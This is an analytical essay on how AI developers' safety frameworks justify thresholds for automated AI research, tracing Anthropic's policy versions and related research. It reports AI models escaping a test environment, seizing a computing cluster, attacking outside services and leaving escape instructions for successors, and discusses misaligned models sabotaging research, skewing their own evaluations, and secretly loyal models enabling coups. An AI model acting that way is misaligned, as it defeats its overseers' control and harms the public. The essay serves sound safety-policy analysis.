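# How frontier AI safety frameworks justify their thresholds for automated AI research

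## What an AI research threshold is and what could justify one

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of advanced AI models names the capabilities that could cause severe harm and commits to safeguards for when its models have them. The first was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. California's law SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk.

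Most frameworks cover biological weapons and hacking. Six of the twelve that METR compared, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also cover AI's ability to do AI research. Each of these three companies sets an AI research threshold, a level of that ability at which it must apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic found in November 2026 that it had reached its own. Such a threshold is harder to justify than the others. Helping an amateur make a pathogen brings someone closer to killing people, whereas speeding up AI research leads sooner to a better model, and whether harm follows depends on who gets that model, how it behaves and whether anyone has had time to test it.

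### How a threshold triggers safeguards

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a capability threshold as half of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays deployment or development if they are not. The company starts with a threat model, which is a plausible path from what an AI model can do to a catastrophe. It sets the threshold at the ability that the path requires, tests its models for that ability, and strengthens its safeguards when a model has it. Karnofsky adds that the possible damage should be very large (he looked for a real chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion) and that the safeguards should be hard to build, because a company doesn't need an elaborate commitment for safeguards it could add quickly.

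Some safeguards control what users can get out of a model, while others protect its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make it up. Training is expensive, but running a finished copy is cheap. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimated that running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Anyone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

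RAND also proposed the scale that developers and their critics now use to discuss such theft. It has five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers that a system can probably withstand. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 most professionals who attack opportunistically, and SL3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking services, and SL5 stops those services' top-priority operations. SL5 security still mostly has to be built, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a specification developed with AI laboratories and government partners, contains requirements that depart significantly from current practice.

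Biological weapons are an example of a complete threat model. Karnofsky argues that few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and that very few of those would want to. A model that advises as well as a human expert would give that expertise to anyone with access, including people who do want to make one. The covid-19 pandemic, with its trillions of dollars in lost output, indicates the possible damage. Hacking is a less clear case because defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, but its threat model still ends in harm to a victim.

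### Why faster research is not yet a reason

Automating AI research does not directly cause catastrophic harm. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion, for instance because a model gave expert help with a biological weapon or carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A model could halve the time needed to train its successor without doing either of these things.

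The worry behind the threshold is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. Karnofsky estimated that the top research teams of 2024 had at most a few hundred people each, and that a model able to do their work could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that copies of such a model could work around the clock, much faster than people, as long as there are chips to run them.

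The loop may also speed up progress less than expected. Experiments need computing power, which automated researchers cannot create by reasoning alone, and each improvement may take more effort than the last. In August 2026, three months before Anthropic's finding, Fist, Khan and colleagues reported conflicting evidence on whether AI progress was speeding up in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* Anthropic's own measurements put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up. They note that full automation might only keep the existing trend going. Experts at the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, also disagreed about how likely the dramatic scenarios are.

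Even if the loop works as feared and automated research makes capabilities grow much faster, that growth alone does not show that a developer needs stronger safeguards. Faster growth brings forward medicines as well as weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers a case in which every historical process speeds up by the same factor. The same events would then happen in the same order, only sooner. Problems arise when some processes don't speed up with the rest, so a developer that justifies a threshold by faster growth has to identify those processes or explain how the people or AI systems that hold the new capabilities will use them.

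A reasonable defense of relying on growth alone is that it serves as an alarm. AI that can do research by itself might create risks in many fields, and Karnofsky, who wanted a short list, chose AI research as the one field to watch. But an alarm is useful only if people would otherwise be unprepared, so this defense depends on a claim about how long preparation takes.

Other companies handle the gap differently. Meta sets no threshold for AI research and treats it as something that might raise a model's other abilities. Its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is meant to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". Amazon sets a threshold that includes harm as a condition. It is met only if the models that AI develops would themselves pose severe risk, for example by speeding up work on chemical or biological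 weapons. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), a test report on one of the company's models, states that accelerated research cycles open the way to covert sabotage or the rapid spread of harmful mechanisms "if misaligned", meaning that the systems pursue aims their developers did not intend.

### Safeguards that fall behind

Lagging safeguards is the reason closest to growth alone, but it adds two premises. The first is that something that protects people from dangerous capabilities does not speed up as much as the capabilities do. The second is that the resulting gap lasts long enough for serious harm to occur.

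If a safeguard takes six months to build, AI advances in that time by half a year's worth of progress at the normal pace, a year's worth at double that pace, and two and a half years' worth at five times that pace. The two faster rates correspond to company thresholds. Since April 2026, Anthropic has defined its threshold as a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and OpenAI's highest level includes a generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. At the fastest rate, a safeguard designed for a company's current model may end up being used on a model that would have taken two and a half years to reach at the normal pace.

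The example assumes that the safeguard still takes six months to build when AI speeds up capabilities research. If AI speeds up both by the same factor, the argument fails. At five times the normal pace, the safeguard takes about five weeks, during which capabilities still advance by half a year's worth of normal progress. In general, if capabilities advance at *s* times the normal pace and safeguard work at *g* times, a safeguard that normally takes six months is finished after *s*/(2*g*) years' worth of capabilities progress. AI will probably speed up safeguard work, but by less than it speeds up capabilities research. For example, it might speed up half of the work, such as writing and testing software, while the other half consists of waiting for hardware, hiring or a vote in a legislature.

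| Pace of AI progress | Progress that passes if safeguard work does not speed up | If half of it speeds up equally | If all of it speeds up equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Double | 1 year | 0.75 years | 0.5 years |
| Five times | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |

The dispute is therefore about the second speed, and Chan and colleagues make the best independent case for worry. Safety is harder to measure than capability, and a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety method look successful, so automated researchers may make less progress on safety than on capability. Laws and institutions already take years to respond to a new technology. Forethought compares a tenfold speed-up in technology to ordinary progress in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

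Chan and colleagues also analyse what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap, since AI produces more code and experiments than people can review, and researchers who no longer do the work lose the knowledge to spot errors. It can also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs, companies can monitor them continuously in a way no human employee would accept, and automated reviewers may catch what people miss. There is some evidence that AI can speed up safety research. Fist and colleagues cite an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement in performance, against 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. However, the problem had a score to improve, and safety work of that kind is probably the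 first that AI will automate. Chan and colleagues want companies to measure whether safety teams as a whole gain as much from AI as other teams, because little data on this exists.

The answer will differ by field. Fist and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, a developer can give defenders early access to a new model so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Nobody can patch the human immune system this way, so the argument from lagging safeguards is stronger for biology.

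### Loss of control

An AI system could also do harm through its own conduct. This would require that AI systems do much of the research with few people checking it, and that some of those systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. They would also have to be able to act on those aims, for example by weakening safeguards or shaping the models they help to build, without anybody noticing in time. Speed makes each of these problems worse, but none of them depends on it. Similarly, lagging safeguards can lead to disaster even when AI is obedient, if the person giving the orders wants a weapon.

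The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act connects the two ideas by listing autonomous creation or improvement of AI models among the possible sources of loss of control. Fist and colleagues give the fullest recent version of the argument. They wrote it for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, shortly after an incident in July 2026. Several unreleased OpenAI models had together broken out of a closed test environment, taken over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. One model reportedly left instructions for later models on how to escape. If a model with such tendencies took full charge of developing its successors, it would have far more room to undermine the safeguards planned for them.

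The incident is good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of a model. It is weaker evidence that unwanted aims can pass from one generation of models to the next, which is the step that matters most to an AI research threshold. Fist and colleagues call this step more speculative and think that much better automated monitoring could deal with it.

### Who holds the capability

Proliferation and concentration of power both concern the people who control an automated researcher, and they point in opposite directions.

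On the first view, the danger is that too many people will have the ability to do AI research. The argument is that this ability is in a model's weights, that someone steals, leaks or releases them, that the new holder can then build dangerous models that were previously out of reach, without the original developer's safeguards, and that some new holders will misuse them. RAND's work on weights is the best support for the early premises, and it records at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The later premises are less secure for AI research than for weapons advice. RAND lists only two things that an abuser of stolen weights needs, the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. Someone who wants to use the model to develop new ones also needs computing power for experiments and training. This suggests that the thieves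 to worry about are states and large companies, which only the upper security levels would stop.

The opposite fear is that too few people will have access to automated AI research. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the most developed argument. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. The first project to automate AI research could pull far ahead of its competitors, and the usual delay of some months between using a model internally and releasing it would then create an enormous difference in power. Automation would also remove the researchers who now need access to the best models for their work and could object to what they see. A chief executive could then have the AI workforce make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to later ones, including those used by the military.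 The argument depends on a large lead, exclusive access, the loss of human checks, and a leader willing to exploit these conditions.

This argument depends on many steps, and Forethought's scenario requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Fist and colleagues include concentration of power among their main risks but call it speculative. The first step is also open to doubt. Andrew Lohn argued in a September 2026 report from CSET's *CyberAI* line of research that winning the AI race does not guarantee economic, social or military benefits unless the winner can turn better AI into an advantage.

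The two reasons also call for different safeguards. RAND's measures against theft include cutting the number of people who can reach the weights. Forethought wants several independent parties to have access to the most powerful capabilities, and security that holds against a company's own senior executives. A developer can partly reconcile these by letting outsiders use a model while keeping its weights secure. But a framework that only tightens security addresses theft and may worsen the concentration of access that concerns Forethought.

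### Racing

Racing depends on what rivals believe. When one developer automates its research, or seems about to, others expect to fall behind permanently. They respond by shortening tests or shifting spending from monitoring to capabilities, and some of the work they skip would have prevented a disaster. Lohn's doubt weakens the argument about racing less than the argument about concentration of power, because developers who wrongly believe a rival's lead will be decisive rush just as much as if they were right.

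Independent writers mostly say that racing worsens other dangers. Fist and colleagues discuss it under loss of control, where pressure to stay at the frontier draws money and attention away from monitoring. Forethought uses it to explain why armies might deploy AI before they have vetted it. Racing is a slightly awkward justification for a threshold in one company's own framework, because a company that strengthens its safeguards on reaching the threshold does not slow its rivals and may fall behind them. It is a better argument for rules that bind everyone. One such proposal came in July 2026, when over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the means to "pace" automated AI research internationally.

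### How to tell which reason a framework gives

Companies seldom lay out their premises in this way. Karnofsky observed in 2024 that they had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they arrived at them, and he did not blame them, since full research would have taken years that they might not have had. METR, in its own account of why developers track AI research, runs several reasons together: capabilities might grow or proliferate faster than anyone can ensure oversight and safeguards. To sort such material one has to ask where in a framework a reason stands. There are four possibilities:

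- The company states the reason as grounds for the AI research threshold.
- The reason appears only in the safeguards that the threshold requires.
- It appears only in the framework's general design, in provisions that apply to every threshold alike.
- It is absent.

Safeguards alone are weaker evidence of a company's reason for setting a threshold, because one safeguard can serve several purposes. Strong protection of model weights guards against theft, preserves a commercial lead, and makes it harder for a model to copy itself to an outside computer.

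Suppose a company wrote in its framework, "Once our models can do the work of our research staff, their capabilities may grow faster than we can test them, so we will protect their weights to SL4." The company states lagging safeguards as grounds, because it says its testing may not keep up. Proliferation appears only in the safeguards: SL4 protects against theft, but the company doesn't say who might steal the weights or what they would do with them. Racing, concentration of power and loss of control are absent. If the framework's introduction allowed the company to relax any of its safeguards once a competitor had released a similar model without them, racing would move from absent to the general design. If the company cut the words "than we can test them", the only ground left would be growth in capabilities.

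The classification also reveals a mismatch between the invented company's concern and its response. The company worries that it cannot test its models fast enough, but it responds by securing the weights, which does not speed up testing.

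## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025. It raised automated AI research tentatively near the end of the 2023 document and made it a formal threshold in 2024. The danger it associated with such research changed from outsiders using a stolen model to AI systems sabotaging the company from inside.

### Replication as the trigger

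In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed its models at ASL-2. A model would need the stronger safeguards of ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomous replication. Autonomous replication is the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers, gather resources and evade shutdown.

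Anthropic planned to test for replication with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. One of the five example tasks was to write a worm that spreads a language-model agent across poorly protected computers. Another was to set up a fake version of Anthropic's service that steals customers' access keys. Only one involved machine learning, and it required retraining an open model to insult anyone who asked for its birthday but otherwise behave normally. A model could therefore have reached ASL-3 without being able to do any AI research.

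Anthropic justified this trigger by the risk of losing control of AI systems. It wrote that autonomous systems might spread and, because methods for steering them were imperfect, act against their designers' intent, even if nobody set out to misuse them. It did not mention faster AI progress as a danger here.

Anthropic mentioned AI research only in some early thoughts on ASL-4, which it expected to revise. Under one possible criterion, a model would reach ASL-4 if its weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program", for instance by letting the program build other ASL-4 systems much sooner. This threat is proliferation, and the threat model is fairly complete because it identifies who would hold the weights and what they would build with them. Anthropic sketched a matching safeguard, under which stealing the weights should be prohibitively costly even for a state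 that has help from many employees and from the model itself. Anthropic did not discuss what automated research might do inside a well-intentioned company.

The general design of the 2023 policy did account for safeguards falling behind capabilities. Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. The promise covered every dangerous capability, so it doesn't explain why AI research is a particular concern.

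### The threshold of October 2024

Anthropic dropped replication as a trigger in version 2.0. It explained that it had chosen replication partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. It no longer thought this level of ability called for ASL-3 safeguards. The two-to-eight-hour tasks, now in software engineering, became a checkpoint. If a model could do a wide range of them, Anthropic would do more testing and prepare safeguards faster.

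Anthropic added an AI research threshold in its place. A model would reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, or by dramatically accelerating progress in AI. In the table of thresholds, Anthropic justified it by the possibility of "rapid and unpredictable advances in AI capabilities and associated risks". This justification rests almost entirely on growth in capabilities, because Anthropic did not explain what the associated risks were or how speed would produce them. In the same table, Anthropic gave a fuller justification for its threshold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It argued that many more people could cause damage with these weapons, and said it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset this.

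The changelog at the end of the document contains a better argument. Anthropic justified the threshold there by lagging safeguards, writing that rapid advances might end up "outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". It did not explain why evaluation would not speed up along with everything else. Other entries in the changelog suggest that Anthropic already found evaluation hard at the normal pace. It lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed teams into running tests when they should have been improving them. It also conceded that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how much margin a model needed below a threshold. These entries don't show that AI couldn't help with testing, but they make it plausible that testing would be a bottleneck.

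Anthropic's other argument in the changelog was that the ability to automate AI research "may also serve as an early warning sign" of the ability to automate research in other fields. This is a claim about what the threshold indicates, so it doesn't fit any of the five routes to harm. It resembles Karnofsky's case for watching AI research as a single alarm for many dangers, and it depends on several assumptions:

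- AI research is among the first kinds of research that AI can automate.
- Models that can do it will be able to do other research before long.
- Automated research in some of those other fields would be dangerous.
- Anthropic or someone else would use the time gained to prepare.

The first assumption is reasonable, because AI research happens mostly on computers and an AI company can observe it among its own staff. But being done on computers also makes AI research easier to automate than work in biology or materials, which often requires physical experiments. This weakens the second assumption, since a model might automate AI research years before it could automate laboratory research. The changelog also doesn't identify the other fields or the harm they could cause. Anthropic supplied part of this information, but not until it rewrote the policy in 2026.

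An early warning would justify more tests in those other fields, but it would not by itself justify the safeguards that Anthropic attached to the threshold, because none of them would make evaluation faster. Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security, which protects model weights against attackers other than states, and said protection against states would probably be needed too, particularly if progress accelerated dramatically. It also expected to require a strong argument about the risk that models would pursue misaligned goals. The policy gives the possibility that safeguards will lag behind as a reason for the threshold, while concerns about proliferation and loss of control appear only in the safeguards it attaches.

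The policy discusses racing between developers only in its general design, where Anthropic became more willing to respond to its competitors. In 2023 Anthropic refused to count other companies' models as part of the background risk against which it judged its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building ever more powerful AI. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

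### Two levels from March 2025

In version 2.1, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, and specified the safeguards for each. The numbering is slightly misleading because AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security rather than ASL-4.

| Level | What a model must be able to do | Security for model weights | Argument about misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3, against attackers other than states | Required: identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level |
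| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling | At least ASL-4, against states | Expected |

Effective scaling measures how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match the combined gain from added computing power and better methods, had methods not improved. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 and improvements made after the main training run a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if two years of this growth happens, or seems set to happen, in one year. That is 35 times 35, which Anthropic rounded to a thousandfold.

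The figure is approximate because the factor of 3 was an informal estimate. With a factor of 2, the threshold would be about 550-fold. Anthropic also applied the measure to the world's most capable model, whoever built it, and did not require evidence that AI had caused the acceleration. A sudden rise in spending on chips could therefore have met the numerical test without any automation of AI research.

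These numbers allow a rough check of the claim that progress could outpace evaluation. Anthropic tested a model fully after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of later improvements, and aimed to finish within about a month. At the historical rate of progress in computing power and algorithms, roughly twelvefold a year, a fourfold rise takes almost seven months. At double that speed, it takes a little over three. A month of testing would therefore still have kept up at the point where AI R&D-5 begins, unless progress kept accelerating. Addressing the risks in time would have been harder. In 2023 Anthropic expected ASL-4 security to need new research and several years of advance planning, and at double speed, four years' worth of progress would take only two.

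The table of thresholds in version 2.1 gives no reason for either AI research level. Anthropic replaced the sentence about rapid and unpredictable advances with only the required safeguards, but kept the explanation in the entry for helping amateurs build weapons. It may just have been shortening the text, since it also gave no reason for a new, higher weapons threshold. The two arguments from October 2024 remained in the changelog as a record of the earlier change. Elsewhere, Anthropic said it chose the capabilities based on commissioned research, expert advice and forecasts, but did not say what these had found about AI research.

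The safeguards are therefore the best evidence of Anthropic's thinking in March 2025. Both AI research thresholds require protection for the model's weights, but neither requires the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, the measures that stop customers from misusing a model. The lower weapons threshold requires both kinds of safeguard. Anthropic was apparently not worried that a customer would use its models to do AI research. This makes sense if it feared that someone would steal a model, which the deployment measures would not prevent, or that the model itself would be dangerous.

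### Sabotage instead of theft

In May 2025, version 2.2 changed one footnote about which insiders ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all state-compromised insiders, and anyone else who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access to them.

Anthropic defended the change by explaining which threats ASL-3 security was meant to address. For weapons, it argued that the danger requires many people to use a model without restrictions, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from one of a few employees stealing the model. For AI R&D-4, it wrote that the threats "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and instead involve sabotage by AI systems acting autonomously inside the company.

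This changes the reason for the lower level to loss of control. An AI system that does a researcher's job could misreport a safety test or tamper with the data used to train its successor, even if its weights never left the company. The speed of progress, which was central to the October 2024 arguments, matters much less here.

The requirement to argue that misaligned goals pose an acceptable risk addresses this threat directly, but ASL-3 security is a poor fit because it is meant to stop attackers from stealing the weights. A company could meet that standard while an AI system quietly corrupted its experiments. An AI system doing research with standing access to training systems would also resemble the kind of insider that version 2.2 had just put out of scope. Some ASL-3 controls would still hinder a saboteur, such as dividing up access, allowing only trusted code and monitoring the company's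 systems. The word "generally" leaves room for some threats that do involve theft, and those threats are the remaining reason to require ASL-3 security at this level.

Anthropic did not extend the argument to AI R&D-5, which still called for protection against states. After May 2025, it gave loss of control as a reason at the lower level, while the safeguards at both levels still addressed proliferation. Concentration of power is absent from all four versions. The May 2025 change also conflicted with Forethought's advice to secure models against a company's own leaders.

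### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic soon had difficulty showing that its models were below the AI R&D-4 threshold. Under its policy, the company had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic could no longer rule out the threshold from test scores alone when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In the model's system card, the report on testing that accompanies a release, it acknowledged that Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores below which it had planned to rule out the threshold easily. The tests consisted of short, well-defined tasks. A junior researcher also has to pursue a project for weeks, work with colleagues and notice when a plan is failing, and Anthropic had no comparable test of these abilities. It therefore also relied on its own impressions and on a survey of 18 employees who were among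 the heaviest users of the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None thought Opus 4.5 could fully replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

In February 2026, Anthropic based its judgement of Opus 4.6 mainly on such impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Again, none believed that the model could do the whole job with the scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) available then or soon. But some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, and in one automated test, experimental scaffolding more than doubled the model's performance. The survey was also so small that even if the 16 had been chosen at random, they could all have agreed while about one in six such employees disagreed.

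METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that scores on most of the tests had reached the ceiling, which left the survey's 16 opinions as the main support for Anthropic's conclusion. It also shows that Anthropic used a version of the early-warning argument in reverse. Because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace junior AI researchers, the company inferred that the risk from its automating any kind of research was very low. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a later model.

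The worry of October 2024 had partly come true. Capabilities had advanced faster than the tests meant to measure them, although Anthropic had not found any dramatic acceleration. Under time pressure, Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated the model, and it recognised that a misaligned model could exploit this to influence its own results. It considered the risk small because it had found no sign of coherent, dangerous goals in the model. Still, the episode is a problem for AI R&D-4 as a measure of sabotage risk, because a model that could not do a junior researcher's whole job already had the access that a saboteur would want.

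Anthropic stopped relying on the threshold when it released Opus 4.5. It promised to publish a sabotage risk report, written to the standard that AI R&D-4 would require, for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It said this would keep it in compliance without "difficult calls about edge cases". It did not produce a full report for Opus 4.5 itself, relying instead on a preliminary audit, which found less misaligned behaviour than in other recent frontier models, and on safeguards it had added since Opus 4.

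Anthropic had already tried out the format in a pilot report on an earlier model, Opus 4, finished in October 2025. The report (Anthropic, 2025) assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the model, although Opus 4 was below the threshold and the policy did not yet require such a report. METR reviewed the pilot with access to an unredacted copy, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from earlier tests of the model's alignment. This gave outsiders more substantial evidence to check than a staff survey.

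The report on Opus 4.6 followed on 10 February. In an accompanying statement, Anthropic (2026) said that the model had not crossed AI R&D-4, but that ruling this out required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. In the report, Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". It considered only harm that comes largely from the model's own actions, and excluded cases in which deliberate human misconduct plays a central part.

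By then, a finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold would have changed almost nothing in practice, because Anthropic already kept the model under ASL-3 security and the sabotage report was meant to satisfy the only other requirement. This approach improved the handling of loss of control, because the company examined the danger without waiting for a model to cross a disputed threshold. It did not address the risk that safeguards would fall behind AI progress, since a report on whether the current model is likely to commit sabotage does not assess how quickly its successors will arrive. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic separated the two problems, with one threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and another for automated research.

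## Anthropic's 2026 policy and the global balance of power

Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The latest version, 3.4, has been in force since 8 July. In version 3.0, Anthropic gave a new reason for monitoring automated research: very fast progress in some fields could upset the balance of power between countries. It also dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short.

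Anthropic's threshold for automated research now covers other fields as well as AI. A model reaches the threshold if it can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research.

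### Why automated research would be dangerous

In October 2024 Anthropic mentioned only "associated risks". The 2026 policy's concern about a sudden shift in power between countries is more specific, and it mostly belongs under concentration of power. A country that automated its weapons research years before its rivals might gain an advantage they could not counter. But Anthropic doesn't describe such a case, and its wording also fits other cases. Automated research might let a small state design weapons that only great powers can design today, which would be proliferation. Or a government that feared falling behind might attack while it still could, before anyone had used the new capability.

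Anthropic's argument about power depends on the shift being "rapid", because countries usually have years to rearm, form alliances or negotiate as their neighbours rise and decline. The argument therefore relies on the unstated assumption that these responses won't speed up as much as research does. This assumption is easy to accept for weapons but harder to apply to energy and robotics, because a country gains little from a better reactor or robot until it has built many of them, and other countries can use that time to respond.

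Anthropic says it tests AI research first because this work probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than work in other fields. These reasons support starting with AI research, but they don't show that it is dangerous. They make the threshold an early warning, as in October 2024, except that Anthropic now names the fields it wants to be warned about. However, a model could transform weapons research without being much use for AI research, and it would not trigger either of Anthropic's tests.

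Evidence from the other fields can partly fill this gap. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of automated research and found the company's evidence inadequate, but still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this conclusion partly on its own evaluations and partly on the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field.

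Anthropic also gives a reason that concerns AI research itself, which is that faster AI progress could make "all of the threats listed above (and more)" develop very quickly. The listed threats are people with basic technical training making chemical or biological weapons, well-funded teams making new kinds of such weapons, and misaligned AI systems committing sabotage in high-stakes settings. The argument therefore no longer rests only on growth in capabilities, because Anthropic describes the harm that each threat leads to. It now also involves proliferation, through the weapons, and loss of control, through the sabotage. Anthropic has applied its safeguards against the first threat since May 2025, so faster progress would mainly bring forward the other two.

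Even so, a threat that arrives sooner is only worse if people are less ready for it. Anthropic had good evidence that they would be. When it announced version 3.0, it said that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial of the biological risk its models posed, but that the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It also said that governments had acted slowly on AI safety while capabilities advanced rapidly. If AI progress doubled in speed, both problems would get worse unless trials and laws sped up too. But Anthropic offered these facts to explain why its old policy had disappointed, not to justify the AI research threshold.

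### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

Anthropic's models can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is a replacement test, which they pass if they could fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would pass. Anthropic doesn't explain the factor of five, but a generous limit makes sense if the cost of running a model of a given ability falls quickly. Because the test concerns what the models could do, they could pass it without Anthropic dismissing anyone. They could also pass without research speeding up, for instance if a shortage of chips held the automated researchers back.

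The alternative is an acceleration test, for which Anthropic sets three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the earlier rate.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity.
- Even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

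Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two years of normal progress into one. In its example, a normal year triples the computing power for training and makes algorithms three times as efficient, an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. Each year multiplies what the previous year achieved, so two years of progress in one would be a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81. Merely doubling the year's improvement, from 9-fold to 18-fold, would be only about a third faster than normal. Anthropic had used the same method in 2025.

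The example also shows why doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double the overall rate of progress. Suppose AI improves algorithms but not the supply of chips, so computing power still grows threefold in a year. Algorithms then have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in that year. At the normal threefold rate this takes three years, so algorithmic progress has to triple for the overall rate to double. Researchers' productivity might have to more than triple if discoveries get harder to make.

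This makes the test hard to meet. AI could do a large share of a company's research, and speed it up considerably, without coming close to doubling total progress. METR had criticised Anthropic's February assessment for missing the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. The acceleration test covers that possibility, but only once the acceleration is very large. Anthropic concedes that adding earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible, but it has not yet done so.

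### Why steady progress does not count

Anthropic changed the acceleration test twice between February and July, and each time it changed what it compares progress with.

| Version | Progress must be double | What AI must contribute | Further acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | The rate of 2018–2024 | A model could produce the doubling | No condition |
| 3.1 (April) | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | Plausibly a substantial part of the doubling | The trend could lead to it |
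| 3.4 (July) | Both that expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI | Plausibly a substantial part of the doubling | The trend seems likely to lead to it |

In version 3.0, Anthropic asked only whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Some readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole. It also added the replacement test and changed the baseline from the historical rate to an estimate of how fast AI would improve if AI contributed little to the research.

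The April baseline, in version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, compared progress with what it would have been without AI, so a developer could meet it even if AI was improving no faster than before. Suppose the fastest pace that developers sustained before AI contributed much was one unit a year. Chips then become scarce and new ideas harder to find, so the pace would fall to half a unit, but AI tools keep it at one. Progress is double what it would have been without AI, which satisfies the comparison in version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be double the fastest earlier pace, measured over at least three generations of models. The developer in this example would have to reach two units a year, four times what it could manage without AI.

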